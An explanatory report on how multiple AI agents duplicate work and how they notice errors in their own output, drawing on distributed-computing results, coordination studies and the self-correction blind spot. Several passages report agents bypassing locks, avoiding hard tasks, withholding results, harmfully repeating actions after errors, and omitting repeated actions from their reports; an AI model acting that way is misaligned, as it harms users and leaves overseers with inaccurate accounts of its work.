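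Tasks listed separately can also overlap in practice, as with the compiler bug that all of Carlini's agents fixed. Dividing a project by file has a similar weakness. In Anthropic's game-building experiments, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly kept to their own files, which reduced conflicts when they combined their code. But keeping to separate files wouldn't stop two agents from writing the same date-handling function.

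### Repeated work when agents can crash

A fixed division of work also leaves an agent's share unfinished if that agent crashes. Other agents can take over, but they may lack information about what it had already finished. Computer scientists study this as the Do-All problem, in which processors must complete a set of tasks even if some processors fail.

*Performing Work Efficiently in the Presence of Faults*, by Dwork, Halpern and Waarts, considers a simplified setting in which processors work in step, know the full list of tasks at the start and fail only by stopping. The tasks are independent, take equal time and do no harm if repeated. At least one processor survives, and the survivors must make sure every task gets done. Even then, if a processor finishes a task but crashes before reporting it, another has "no choice but to repeat" the task.

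Suppose k processors must complete n tasks. Without messages, the only safe method is for every processor to do every task, so the group may perform k × n tasks. Alternatively, one processor can work at a time and report each finished task to all the others. If it crashes, the next one takes over. Each of the first k − 1 processors can waste at most one unreported task, so the total is at most n + k − 1.

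With 16 processors and 160 tasks, for example, the silent method can take 2,560 task executions. The reporting method takes at most 175 but may need almost 2,560 messages. Dwork and colleagues found a compromise in which the active processor reports often to a small group and only occasionally to everyone. In this example, it takes at most 480 executions and 576 messages. Agents therefore need to report some of their progress, but not all of it, to avoid most repetition.

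Chlebus, Gąsieniec and colleagues (2014), in *Doing-it-All with Bounded Work and Communication*, observe that a processor can directly learn that a task is complete only by doing it or by receiving a message that another processor has done it. They also cite a lower bound on total work when processors can crash, which grows in proportion to n + k log k / log log k. The total includes idle time as well as task executions, so the extra term is not purely repeated work.

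Many jobs for AI agents don't satisfy these assumptions. Sending an invoice twice does harm, and tasks in a software project often depend on one another. But an agent that takes over from a crashed one still has to redo any work it can't confirm was finished, or risk leaving it undone.

### Repeated work before agents first make contact

Malewicz, Russell and Shvartsman (2000), in *Distributed cooperation during the absence of communication*, study how many tasks two processors will both have done by the time they meet. The processors start in isolation and may make contact later, but they don't know when or which of them will meet. Each knows the full list of independent tasks and must be ready to complete it alone. Because processors may work at different speeds, two of them can have done different amounts when they meet.

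Two agents can minimize duplicated work by going through the same task list from opposite ends. With 100 tasks, they repeat nothing if one completes 40 and the other 50. If they complete 70 and 60, they have 30 in common, which is the minimum because 130 executions can't cover more than 100 tasks.

With more agents, no set of schedules can keep every pair apart for long. Suppose ten agents have each done 30 of 100 tasks. They have performed 300 executions, or three per task on average. A task that three agents have done is shared by three pairs of agents, so if the work is spread evenly there are 100 × 3 = 300 cases of a pair sharing a task. An uneven spread would only produce more. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and 300 / 45 is about 6.7, so some pair must share at least seven tasks. In general, when k agents have each done a of n tasks, some pair shares at least

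a(ka − n) / ((k − 1)n).

This is the equal-progress case of a more general bound in *Cooperation in the Absence of Communication*, a book chapter on these results. The table shows how the forced overlap grows for ten agents and 100 tasks, alongside the average overlap, a²/n, when each agent does the tasks in random order.

| Tasks done by each agent | Overlap that some pair must have | Average overlap of a pair in random order |
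|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 20 | at least 3 | 4 |
| 30 | at least 7 | 9 |
| 50 | at least 23 | 25 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

If each agent does at most ten tasks, a fixed division avoids all repetition. Beyond ten, even the best schedules must overlap somewhat, and random order is not much worse. Malewicz and colleagues show that, with high probability, the overlap between randomly ordered schedules stays close to its average.

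Careful planning reduces duplication most at the beginning. A construction from finite geometry assigns each of 91 agents ten of 91 tasks so that any two agents share exactly one. Once each agent has done 11, some pair must share at least two. *Optimal scheduling for disconnected cooperation* (2001) gives fixed schedules that come very close to the lower bound on overlap in their later stages. An agent can follow such a schedule knowing only its own number and how many agents and tasks there are, but it can't tell from its own progress which tasks others have repeated.

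### Searching without coordination

In a search, only one agent needs to succeed, so repeated work does harm by delaying the first success. Fraigniaud and his co-authors imagine an adversary hiding a treasure in one of an endless row of numbered boxes. The searchers are identical except for their random choices. Each remembers which boxes it has opened, but they cannot communicate until one of them finds the treasure.

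If k searchers could divide the boxes by number, they would find the treasure k times as fast as one searcher. Fraigniaud and colleagues prove that, for treasures far along the row, the best possible speed-up without coordination is

(k/4)(1 + 1/k)².

Two searchers are only 9/8 times as fast as one, and ten are about three times as fast. A simple method achieves these speedups. With ten searchers, each opens two boxes at random from the first 11, then two from the first 22, then two from the first 33, and so on, never reopening a box it has already tried. Much of the repetition comes from the early boxes. No searcher can tell whether another has opened box 5, so each must be fairly likely to open it itself. If each searcher has missed a box with probability q, all k have missed it with probability q^k, as in the formula for distinct tasks.

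The penalty for not coordinating is smaller when the searchers know more about where the treasure is likely to be. Korman and Rodeh (2017), in *Parallel Search with no Coordination*, consider a treasure placed at random according to known probabilities. If it is equally likely to be in any of M boxes, the best uncoordinated method is for each of the k searchers to pick at random among the boxes it hasn't opened. The expected time is then about M/(k + 1), compared with M/(2k) when the searchers divide the boxes between them. For 1,000 boxes and ten searchers, that is about 91 steps instead of 50, and a single searcher would need about 500. As the number of searchers grows, uncoordinated search approaches twice the coordinated time. If the searchers know only which boxes are more likely than others, the paper's guarantee rises to about four times the coordinated time.

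These penalties may be acceptable when coordination is difficult or unreliable, because the uncoordinated methods keep working if some searchers crash. But the results assume that the searchers choose independently and follow the prescribed probabilities. They also count only the work wasted by opening the same box twice, since an empty box reveals nothing about which of the others holds the treasure. In many real searches, one result can rule out many other possibilities, so agents that don't share results also waste time on ideas that another agent has already refuted.

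In *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 40 agents on searches of this kind, including one for a hidden combination of settings in aircraft collision-avoidance software. Their theory predicts how many others each agent must be able to exchange results with before wrong hypotheses start to die out. It assumes that agents choose their experiments randomly and independently. Simple rule-based agents matched the predictions closely, scoring between 0.93 and 0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agents running on language models, including GPT-6 Luna, matched them only partly. Zheng and colleagues found that these agents sometimes herded towards the same candidates, chose experiments strategically or didn't pass on their results. The best independent methods take two and four times as long as coordinated search, so agents that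 herd in this way would probably do worse.

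## Whether shared records let agents notice duplication in time

An agent can find out about other agents' work by reading a shared log, task list or code repository. Whether it finds out soon enough to save effort depends on what the other agents record, when they record it, and when the agent reads it.

### Finished work, current work and intentions

Suppose agent A has built a login page, is now fixing a bug in the password reset, and plans to write tests for both. Agent B is looking for a task.

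B can find the login page in the shared repository. Records of finished work are the most reliable kind, because B can open the page and try it. But the page appears there only once A has finished, and B could have built another one by then. To learn about the bug fix, B needs a record of current work, such as a log that A updates whenever it starts something. This record comes early enough to save effort, but it doesn't show whether A will succeed. B can learn about the tests only if A has written down its plans, which may still change.

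Unrecorded intentions matter because agents on the same model often choose the same next step. Zhang and colleagues had three agents start from the same code and choose their own next step without communicating. In each of three runs, at some point all three agents built the same feature.

### The gap between checking and acting

A complete record can still be out of date by the time an agent acts on it. Suppose agent A reads the task list at 10:00 and agent B reads it at 10:01, and both see that nobody has claimed the login tests. A claims them at 10:02, and B does so at 10:03. Both agents then write the tests, even though each checked the list before starting.

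After an agent reads the shared list, another agent can choose the same task until the first agent's claim becomes visible. Programmers call this a check-then-act error. Suppose two agents each look for work at a random moment in the same hour, and both would choose the login tests. If a claim becomes visible two minutes after its owner reads the list, the later agent misses the earlier claim about 7% of the time. If the gap is ten minutes, the later agent misses it about 31% of the time. Language-model agents can have gaps this long because they may read files and reason for several minutes before they write anything down.

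Checking again just before starting shortens the gap between the check and the claim. An atomic claim removes the gap by doing both in one step, so no other agent can act in between. The program that stores the list accepts the first claim on a task and rejects any later one. A lock is a claim that stays in force until its owner releases it.

In Carlini's compiler project, agents claimed tasks using files, such as "parse_if_statement.txt", that worked as locks. The agents worked on separate copies of the project and sent their changes to a central copy through Git, a version-control program. Git rejects an update from a copy that has fallen behind the central one. If two agents tried to claim the same task, the slower one therefore had to fetch the latest changes. It then found the other agent's file and chose a different task.

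Atomic claims reveal duplication only if both agents give the task the same name. If one creates "parse_if_statement.txt" and the other creates "if_parser.txt", Git accepts both files. *Multi-Agent Systems*, AI Engineer's guide for developers, notes that unique task numbers have the same problem, since two tasks with different numbers can be about the same bug. Atomic claims are therefore most useful when agents choose from a list with fixed names, such as a list of failing tests.

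Agents can also manage locks badly. Cursor first had agents with equal status coordinate through one shared file, and found that they held locks for too long or forgot to release them. Some changed the file without taking the lock. Cursor reports that twenty agents slowed to the speed of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting. The company then let agents read the file freely and rejected a change only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was simpler and more robust, but the agents now avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes.

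If an agent crashes while holding the lock on a task, no other agent can take over the task. Developers can make locks expire, but a slow agent may still be working when its lock expires and a replacement starts. AI Engineer describes a standard remedy, in which each new owner of a task gets a higher number and the shared store rejects results that arrive with an older number. This stops the slow agent from overwriting its replacement's work, but both agents may still have done the whole task.

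### Two features built twice in 13 minutes

CORAL is a research system in which agents choose their own experiments and share results and notes. Zhang and colleagues ran it with Codex and GPT-5.5 to compare it with their own system. In one run, four agents had to rewrite libexpat, a library for reading XML files, in assembly language. An automatic evaluator scored each of their 290 attempts. The researchers traced what happened between two of the agents, A and B, about three hours into the run.

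A had just changed the program to reject undeclared prefixes, which are short labels that stand for longer names in XML. This raised the best score from 7.10 to 8.42. B then began a new session, read the log of attempts and started from A's version. Both agents next chose to make the program reject attributes that look different but are identical because their prefixes stand for the same longer name. A submitted this change and scored 8.74. Two minutes later, B submitted nearly identical code and got the same score.

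Agent B had read the log only at the start of its session, before agent A's new version was there. Checking again just before submitting would have revealed the duplicate, but B would already have done the work. A record of what A was currently doing might have let B avoid the duplicate work.

Both agents noticed the overlap afterwards, although only A described it as a duplicate. Each then decided to fix the misuse of certain reserved prefixes next. This time B posted a note claiming the job, and wrote that it wanted its teammates to avoid duplicating its work. A had last checked the notes before B posted, and it built the same feature. A submitted first and scored 9.79, and B's version later got the same score.

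| Attempt | Hours into the run | Agent | Feature | Score | Gain over its own starting version | Gain over the best score so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 2.82 | A | Duplicate attributes | 8.74 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 102 | 2.85 | B | Duplicate attributes | 8.74 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 104 | 2.99 | A | Reserved prefixes | 9.79 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 107 | 3.03 | B | Reserved prefixes | 9.79 | 1.05 | 0 |

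B's claim came before A's submission, but it was only a note, and nothing required A to read it. If each agent had needed to claim the job atomically before starting, B's claim would probably have stopped A, provided both described the job in the same way.

CORAL's feedback to its agents also hid the duplication. It marked both of B's attempts as improvements because it compared each one with its parent, the version B had started from. B's second attempt was 1.05 points better than its parent but did not improve on the group's existing best result. An agent relying on this label would have had no reason to suspect that its work was redundant.

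In another CORAL run, the shared notes first helped an agent recover lost work and then led to more duplication. One agent had added some number formats to a compiler for the Lua programming language, but a version without them later became the top scorer. More than two hours after the original note about the formats, another agent read it, noticed that they were missing and rebuilt them, which raised the best score from 88.46 to 89.01. A third agent, which had begun its session before that result appeared, read the same note and rebuilt the formats too. A fourth agent later rebuilt them again, and neither repeat improved on 89.01. By the end of the run, the agents had written more than 300 files of notes.

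These cases show that agents can recognize a duplicate, try to prevent the next one, and still fail because of when they read the record. The researchers chose the cases to illustrate this problem, so the cases don't show how often it occurs. In Zhang and colleagues' own system, an Advisor assigns the tasks, so the system doesn't rely on such notes.

### When every agent meets the same obstacle

The locks Carlini's agents used to reserve tasks stopped helping once all 16 agents hit the same bug while compiling the Linux kernel. Locks help only when there are several tasks to divide among agents. Even if one agent had reserved that bug, the other 15 would have had nothing else in the kernel to work on until it was fixed.

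Carlini solved this by having the agents test their compiler on different files. A new test compiled a random selection of most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the files that the agents' compiler had handled. If it failed, the agent could switch some of those files to GCC to narrow down the cause. Agents with different random selections could therefore find different bugs. Some faults appeared only when the agents' compiler handled two particular files together, and these needed further tests.

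Task claims also did not stop agents from writing the same code as part of different tasks. Carlini observed that models often write new code for something the project can already do, and gave one agent the job of merging the duplicates.

Overlapping changes are common in newer systems too. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,062 runs in which Codex, Claude Code or Kimi Code could start subagents. Annotators found 804 coordination failures in 650 of these runs. In 26.5% of the failures, agents had changed the same or related files without coordinating. In one Codex run, the main agent had already written and built a program when a subagent replaced the main file with its own version, and the main agent had to reconcile the two. Such conflicts don't always involve duplicated work, since two agents can change the same file for different reasons.

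One remedy is for software to record what agents read and write, instead of relying on the agents' descriptions of their tasks. Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2027), in *Tracking State Footprints*, point out that current systems usually track only the order of tasks. They propose also recording each task's "footprint", meaning what it reads and writes, and treating two tasks as conflicting if one writes something that the other reads or writes. In their example, two agents update separate parts of a program but both edit one shared test file, and one agent's edit silently replaces the other's. A footprint would reveal that overlap whatever the tasks were called, but it would not reveal that two agents had written the same function in different files.

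### Agents that stop when they find an overlap

The strongest evidence that agents can detect duplication comes from an experiment in *GitSwarm* (Shah, Samanta and colleagues, 2026). Identical agents, called workers, built on one another's results in a shared repository. Each worker chose its own task and finished by publishing a contribution, nominating an existing version as the final answer, or abstaining. A worker could abstain if others had already done equivalent work or were doing it. Abstaining did not use up the run's budget of workers, because the system started a replacement.

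The workers had records of finished work, current work and intentions. The repository held everything that workers had published. Each worker also kept a public log and, before editing, had to announce there what it would deliver and under what conditions it would give up. Other workers could read this log and look at the worker's unfinished changes.

On ProgramBench, workers rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy they can run but not read. Five worked at a time, and about one in six abstained because of an overlap. The researchers reviewed 1,422 of these abstentions without looking at the scores and reached a verdict on all but one. They judged 1,349, or 94.9%, to be justified, meaning the work the abstaining worker had cited did appear and covered what that worker had intended to do. In the other 72, the cited work failed or the worker had relied on poor evidence of an overlap.

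Many of the alarms were correct but late. Among workers that had cited only published work, the researchers could identify the matching contribution in 419 cases. In 407 of these (97%), it had appeared after the abstaining worker started, so the worker could not have found it by checking the repository at the beginning. About 99% of these workers had built and tested their own version by the time they stopped, so abstaining kept duplicates out of the repository but did not save the effort of producing them.

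In 71.5% of these cases, the worker had seen the other's announcement and carried on. This can be reasonable, since announced work may never arrive. But in the runs with a budget of 100 workers, only 3.1% of the workers that counted towards the budget ended without an accepted result, so waiting would usually have been safe. A few workers planned to wait or to check again before publishing.

Most abstaining workers on ProgramBench cited work that was still in progress, so these late cases are not typical. Abstaining workers used only 6–7% of all tokens. If they made up a sixth of the workers, each used on average about a third as many tokens as a worker who did not abstain. Abstaining therefore probably saved much effort on average.

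Workers writing mathematical proofs abstained less often, in under 2.7% of cases, and usually sooner. Of these 273 abstentions, 268 cited a proof already in the repository. These workers stopped after a median of five to seven tool uses, because they could find a finished proof. The researchers confirmed that the cited work existed in nearly every case, but did not judge whether the proofs were equivalent.

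Reviewing abstentions shows how often abstaining agents are right, but not how many duplicates agents miss. Suppose 20 of 120 workers abstain and 19 of them are right, so 95% of abstentions are correct. If 10 of the other 100 workers each publish a duplicate without noticing, the group has caught 19 of 29 duplicates, or 66%. If 40 do, it has caught 19 of 59, or 32%. Finding the missed duplicates requires comparing the contributions that workers did publish.

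Shah and colleagues report that later workers named 94.7% of ProgramBench contributions as a source. This suggests that few contributions were ignored, but it doesn't rule out duplication, because a worker can name both a duplicate and the original. Late in the runs with 100 workers, each worker could choose from roughly 72 earlier versions and opened about six, using summaries to decide which. A worker could easily repeat something in a version it hadn't opened if the summary didn't mention it.

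### Seeing what a partner is doing

Records of objects and records of activity can have different effects. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) tested them separately in a simulated house, where a simulated human and a robot, each controlled by a language model, do chores such as moving plates to the kitchen. Both know the layout but have to find the objects, and they cannot send each other messages.

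The researchers could switch three features on or off. The first let an agent see its partner's current action, such as picking up an apple, when both were in the same room. The second made agents in the same room share what they knew about where objects were. The third told each agent to predict its partner's next action before choosing its own. The researchers ran all eight combinations with four models, on 1,000 tasks each.

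The measure of wasted work was "extraneous effort", the ratio of unnecessary rearrangements to all actions. It includes duplication, such as moving a plate that the agent's partner has already dealt with, but also other unnecessary rearrangements, such as moving a lamp not mentioned in the task. The table gives the percentages for runs without prediction.

| Model | Neither kind of information | Partner's activity | Object locations | Both |
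|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.3 | 58.5 | 69.6 | 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39.4 | 36.5 | 43.0 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 44.3 | 33.0 | 38.2 | 33.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2 | 28.1 | 34.8 | 27.5 |

Extraneous effort fell for every model when agents could see their partner's activity. Sharing object locations helped Gemini and DeepSeek but made things worse for the two Llama models. The researchers suggest this is because the information came without a source, though they didn't test this explanation directly. An agent might learn that a cup was now in the kitchen but not that its partner had put it there. Agents that could see their partner's activity also saw whatever the partner could see at that moment, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra view of the room.

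In a further test, the two Llama models always had the location of every object. About 94% of the smaller model's extraneous effort remained, as did about 86% of the larger model's. The researchers conclude that most redundant work is a coordination failure that information about objects does not fix. That may be true, but the measure can't establish it, because some of the remaining effort may come from agents choosing the wrong object or misreading the task. The smaller model still had an extraneous effort of 58.5% when it could see its partner's activity. Giving the same tasks to a single agent would help distinguish poor coordination from poor planning.

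Asking agents to predict each other lowered the share of tasks completed in 19 of 20 comparisons, including all four in which agents knew where everything was. In the comparisons without complete knowledge, the falls ranged from 2.1 to 7.1 percentage points. The one exception was a small rise for the 8B model, well within the range of chance. Each setting had only one run, so a single difference of a few points means little, but the consistency across comparisons is harder to attribute to chance.

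Prediction also reduced extraneous effort in 11 of the 16 comparisons without complete knowledge, so extra duplication probably didn't cause the agents' failures. More likely, they left jobs to each other. A robot that wrongly predicts that the human will fetch the cup may do something else, and then nobody fetches it. Wrong predictions were common. Even with complete knowledge of the objects, the Llama models named the type of their partner's next action correctly less than half the time. The prediction prompt was also longer and described the partner's abilities, which may explain some of the harm.

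### Repeating actions after an error

An agent can also repeat its own or a predecessor's work if the record of that work is incomplete. Mraz and colleagues describe an agent that crashes after considering several edits but before writing any. Its replacement must redo the reasoning or guess at earlier progress from whatever files the first agent left. In 25 of the failures Li and colleagues identified, a replacement subagent repeated earlier work whose findings it had not received. In one case, Claude Code restarted a stalled design task several times with the same instructions. Each new subagent reread the source code and reran the same checks, and time ran out before any agent had written the main file.

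Even without a crash, agents often repeat actions after an ordinary error. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) studied agents that write blocks of code to operate other software. One block might add a product to a shopping cart, save an address and place an order. If the order fails, the product is already in the cart and the address is already saved, but the agent receives only an error message. If it rewrites the block and reruns all of it, it may add the product a second time.

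Trofimov and Novikov searched 13,988 recorded runs in a simulated set of apps and found 1,897 failed blocks that contained at least one such change before the error. In 70.6% of these cases, the agent issued the same changes again. Many repeats are harmless; for example, saving a setting twice has the same result as saving it once. To measure harm, they sampled 200 cases. In 143 of them, they could confirm that part of the block had taken effect and could tell how the case ended, and the agent's recovery did harm in 30 of those. Adjusted for how the sample was drawn, the rate of harm is 24.6% (uncertainty range about 16% to 34%). This figure comes mostly from older models and a simulated shop, so it may not apply to current agents.

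Checking each new action against a ledger of past ones can catch some duplication, but a third of the harmful recoveries involved none. In those cases, the agent deleted something it should have kept or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. Across all the harmful cases in the sample, including those with unconfirmed earlier changes, a simple check for repeated actions caught 75% of the duplications but only 41% of all harm.

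A ledger also needs a way to tell whether two actions are the same. Many online services let a program attach an identifier to each request, and if the same identifier arrives twice, they return the earlier result instead of acting again. Trofimov and Novikov tried this in a pilot with 17 cases and one small model. The identifiers did not detectably reduce harm, because the model gave new ones to operations it had already carried out.

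Comparing the contents of the requests instead would have flagged every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries, depending on how strict the comparison was. But in 30 of the confirmed cases, most of them harmless, it would also have flagged actions that the task required. For example, an agent that adds a product to its cart and then empties the cart may need to add the same product again. The two requests are identical, and only the current state of the cart and the goal of the task show that the second is necessary.

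## Whether agents notice errors in their own work

An agent often lacks the information to notice that it is duplicating another agent's work, but it may have all the information it needs to notice its own errors. Suppose an agent reads a table showing that a factory made 5,000 chips in March, but writes 50,000 in its report. The table and the report are both in its context, so it could find the mistake by comparing them.

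An agent may leave an error in its own work because it lacks the knowledge to recognize it. For example, an agent that doesn't know the leap-year rule for century years can reread its leap-year function many times and find nothing wrong. Or the agent may have the knowledge but fail to apply it, as when a model corrects "1 + 1 = 3" in a user's message but leaves it in its own answer. An agent that lacks the knowledge needs a more capable model or an outside source, while a change of prompt or training may be enough for one that fails to apply it.

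### Early tests of self-correction

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang and colleagues asked models to review and revise their answers to reasoning problems without outside feedback. Accuracy often failed to improve, and sometimes it fell.

A model's score can fall when it reviews all its answers, because it may change some right answers to wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 problems right. On review it fixes 5 of its 20 wrong answers but changes 8 right answers to wrong ones, so its score drops to 77. If someone with the answer key let it revise only the wrong answers, its score would rise to 85. Some earlier reports of successful self-correction had used the correct answers to decide which answers the model should revise.

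Later evidence supported this. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reports that a survey by Kamoi and colleagues found no successful self-correction from prompting alone, except on tasks unusually well suited to it.

Many of today's agents can get outside feedback that the models in Huang's 2023 study lacked. A coding agent, for example, can run a test and read the error message. The study's result is more relevant to work that cannot be tested this way, such as deciding whether a source supports a claim. The study also left open whether the models lacked knowledge or failed to apply it.

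### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by showing models the same wrong answer in two places. In one condition, Tsui put the answer in the user's turn and let the model reply. In the other, Tsui put it in the model's own turn, as if the model had just written it, and let the model continue from there. A model that corrects the error only in the user's turn must have had the knowledge to correct it.

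Tsui calls the gap the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's turn).

Accuracy here is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right final answer despite the error. If a model is right in 80 of 100 cases when the error is in the user's turn and in 20 of 100 when the error is in its own, its blind spot is 1 − 20/80, or 75%. Because the formula uses the ratio of the two accuracies, a model that is right in 4 of 100 cases with user errors and 1 of 100 with its own also has a blind spot of 75%. The figure therefore doesn't show how many errors a model misses overall.

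The benchmark has three sets of problems: 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school maths problems into which GPT-4.1 inserted a mistake, and 448 harder maths problems with mistakes that language models made when solving them. Tsui tested 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering, and their average blind spot was 64.5%. The blind spot of Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, was 41.4%.

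Tsui then added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's turn, which reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The table gives the average accuracy of the 14 models.

| Problems | Error in the model's turn | The same, followed by "Wait" | Error in the user's turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 49.9% | 95.7% | 91.0% |
| School maths | 18.3% | 79.6% | 88.1% |
| Harder maths | 20.0% | 50.4% | 62.0% |

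The models could have corrected most of the errors they left in the school maths problems. But every answer in the benchmark is wrong, so these results don't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer.

The two conditions differ in the answer's position in the conversation as well as its attribution. A model can stop after "The answer is 3" in its own turn, but a user's message calls for a reply. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the two. Part of the 64.5% may therefore come from models that stopped writing, and adding "Wait" makes stopping much less natural.

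Training can also reduce the blind spot. Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, and its blind spot fell by 76.0%. On the school problems, its accuracy rose from 1.9% to 36.3% when the error was in its own turn and fell from 65.2% to 55.6% when the error was in the user's turn. Both changes lower the blind spot under the formula, but most of the reduction came from the model correcting more of its own errors. More than 98% of the examples came from subjects other than maths, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of correcting itself.

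### Errors that the models made themselves

Inserting errors is convenient for an experiment, but the model might never have made those errors itself. A model that can solve a problem has a good chance of recognizing a bad solution to it, whereas its own errors tend to occur where its knowledge is weak.

Tsui therefore ran a harder test on three small models, Qwen2 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Tsui took wrong answers that each model had given to maths and factual questions and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same model as if a user had written them. The models then reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases.

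The lowest and highest rates both come from Llama, one on a set of maths errors and the other on a set of factual errors. Each group contained 76 to 274 errors, so the exact rates are uncertain. Leaving out the hardest competition problems raised the rates on the main set of maths errors to between 10.5% and 12.5%.

On the school problems, by contrast, Llama corrected 65.2% of the errors inserted in the user's turn. If an agent like these left 1,000 of its own errors in a project, presenting them as someone else's would lead it to correct roughly 40 to 110. Relabeling an error doesn't give the model new knowledge, so if it has misunderstood a method or believes a false fact, its answer will look right to it no matter who supposedly wrote it.

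The range is a lower bound on the errors that the models knew enough to catch, because a model may know enough to correct an error and still miss it in a user's message. A different prompt or more time to reason might help. The test also leaves out errors that the models corrected while writing, which were probably the easier ones. Tsui cautions that the 64.5% average does not estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in ordinary use.

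More capable models might recognize more of their own errors, but they also make fewer easy ones. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that two weaker models corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one, and proposed that stronger models make "deeper" errors, which are harder to fix. The weaker models could have higher correction rates simply because more of their errors are easy to fix. A model that fails 40 of 100 problems probably makes some careless slips, while one that fails only 5 is left with the hardest problems.

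### Why models miss errors they could correct

Tsui's main explanation is the training data. Developers have often trained chat models on polished answers, which rarely contain a mistake followed by a correction. Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm" in several datasets, and in five ordinary ones, at least three quarters of the examples contained none. In two large datasets generated by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. These counts are a rough measure, since "However" often has nothing to do with a correction. The training experiment is better evidence, although it involved only one small model.

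The role markers in the conversation also have their own effect. Tsui recorded a model's internal activations when an error was in its own turn and when the error was in the user's turn, and took the average difference. Shifting the activations by this difference while the model processed errors in its own turn raised Llama's accuracy on the school problems from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect. The improved accuracy was still far below the 65.2% for errors in the user's turn. Adding "Wait" changed the activations in an almost unrelated direction, so the role can't be the only cause.

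In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's ability to catch an error depends on the role in which the error appears. They inserted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and asked the model to audit that reasoning. In some runs they also repeated the claim as a user's message, a tool's result or a note from the system's memory. They counted a success only if the model explicitly identified the claim as wrong, so simply stopping didn't count.

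Repeating the claim in one of these outside roles significantly improved the success rate in 10 of 12 combinations of model and subject. The best role typically raised it by 23 to 93 percentage points. On maths problems, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 53.3% of the errors in its own reasoning and 93.3% when the claim also appeared in a user's message. The researchers had selected problems on which each model failed to correct the error without an audit, so these rates don't describe ordinary work.

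Repeating a claim also draws the model's attention to it, which could explain the gain. But when the researchers repeated the claim inside the model's own reasoning, the rate rose by only 6.7 points, which could be due to chance. With Qwen2.5 72B, they also marked off the repeated claim without giving it an outside role. Brackets or a simple label raised the rate from 16.7% to between 33.3% and 40.0%, and presenting the claim as a memory note raised it to 70.0%. Chen and colleagues conclude that models need an error to appear as a separate object that they can name and reject.

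The change of role mostly helped models flag errors. It made little difference to final answers, which were often right even when the model didn't mention the wrong claim. Flagging still matters in a multi-agent system because another agent may read the uncorrected claim in a log and rely on it.

A more serious limitation is that the researchers knew which claim to repeat, whereas an agent checking its own work has to find the error first. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tyen and colleagues in which models could not find errors but could repair them once given the location.

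### A mathematical explanation that fails

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose that the blind spot follows from the way errors spread through a model's internal state. Let h_t be the state after step t. The matrix

J_t = ∂h_t / ∂h_(t−1)

describes how a small disturbance in one state affects the next. Multiplying these matrices together gives a matrix F for the whole text. The spectral radius of F, written ρ, is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. If F acts on a disturbance again and again, every disturbance dies out when ρ is below 1, while some persist or grow when ρ is 1 or more. Petrova and Vejsiu's main theorem states that a model has the blind spot exactly when ρ ≥ 1.

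The proof doesn't establish this. It treats a persistent disturbance as one the model cannot detect, but a growing error could just as well be easier to notice. It also assumes the model can evaluate an outsider's error separately from its own, which is the difference the theorem should explain.

The explanation of "Wait" has a plainer mistake. Petrova and Vejsiu give each correction word a strength κ and state that the word works if

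κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ).

Their calculation gives the opposite inequality, with κ below this threshold, and they reverse it without a valid reason. When ρ ≥ 1, which is when the blind spot supposedly occurs, the threshold is zero or negative, so practically any word would work. To match Tsui's result for "Wait", they use ρ = 0.95, but their main theorem rules out a blind spot at that value.

The reported experiments don't resolve the problems with the argument. Two conventionally trained text models had ρ above 1 and large blind spots, while two models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, had ρ below 1 and small blind spots. The difference in training could explain both the ρ values and the sizes of the blind spots. The figures also conflict, since one table gives an average blind spot of 64.5% for these four models, but the individual rates in another average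 35.7%. There is therefore much better evidence for the training data and the conversational role as causes.

### Reasoning models and newer agents

Reasoning models learn to write out long working, often including corrections, before they answer. In Tsui's tests, their blind spot was small and sometimes negative, meaning they corrected more errors in their own turn than in the user's. When the error was in its own turn, Qwen3 14B averaged 11.7% accuracy with reasoning off and 84.3% with it on. Adding "Wait" with reasoning off raised accuracy to 86.8%, so much of the benefit seems to come from getting the model to re-examine what it has written.

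Chen and colleagues found a less uniform pattern. DeepSeek-R1 flagged the wrong claim every time, wherever it appeared, though the researchers ran only 10 to 13 trials per condition. Qwen3 30B, also with reasoning turned on, flagged 53.3% of errors in its own reasoning and 83.3% when those errors also appeared as memory notes.

Training models to reason is probably the most important change since Huang's 2023 study. The leading models now reason before they answer, so the 64.5% average is a poor guide to their behaviour. These models' blind spot is also hard to measure with Tsui's method, because most commercial models don't let users write text into the model's turn.

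Recent agents can still fail to report errors that appear in their own history. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, most agents that repeated an action didn't mention the repetition. It's unclear from their reports whether they missed it or noticed it and left it out.

### Leniency towards one's own output

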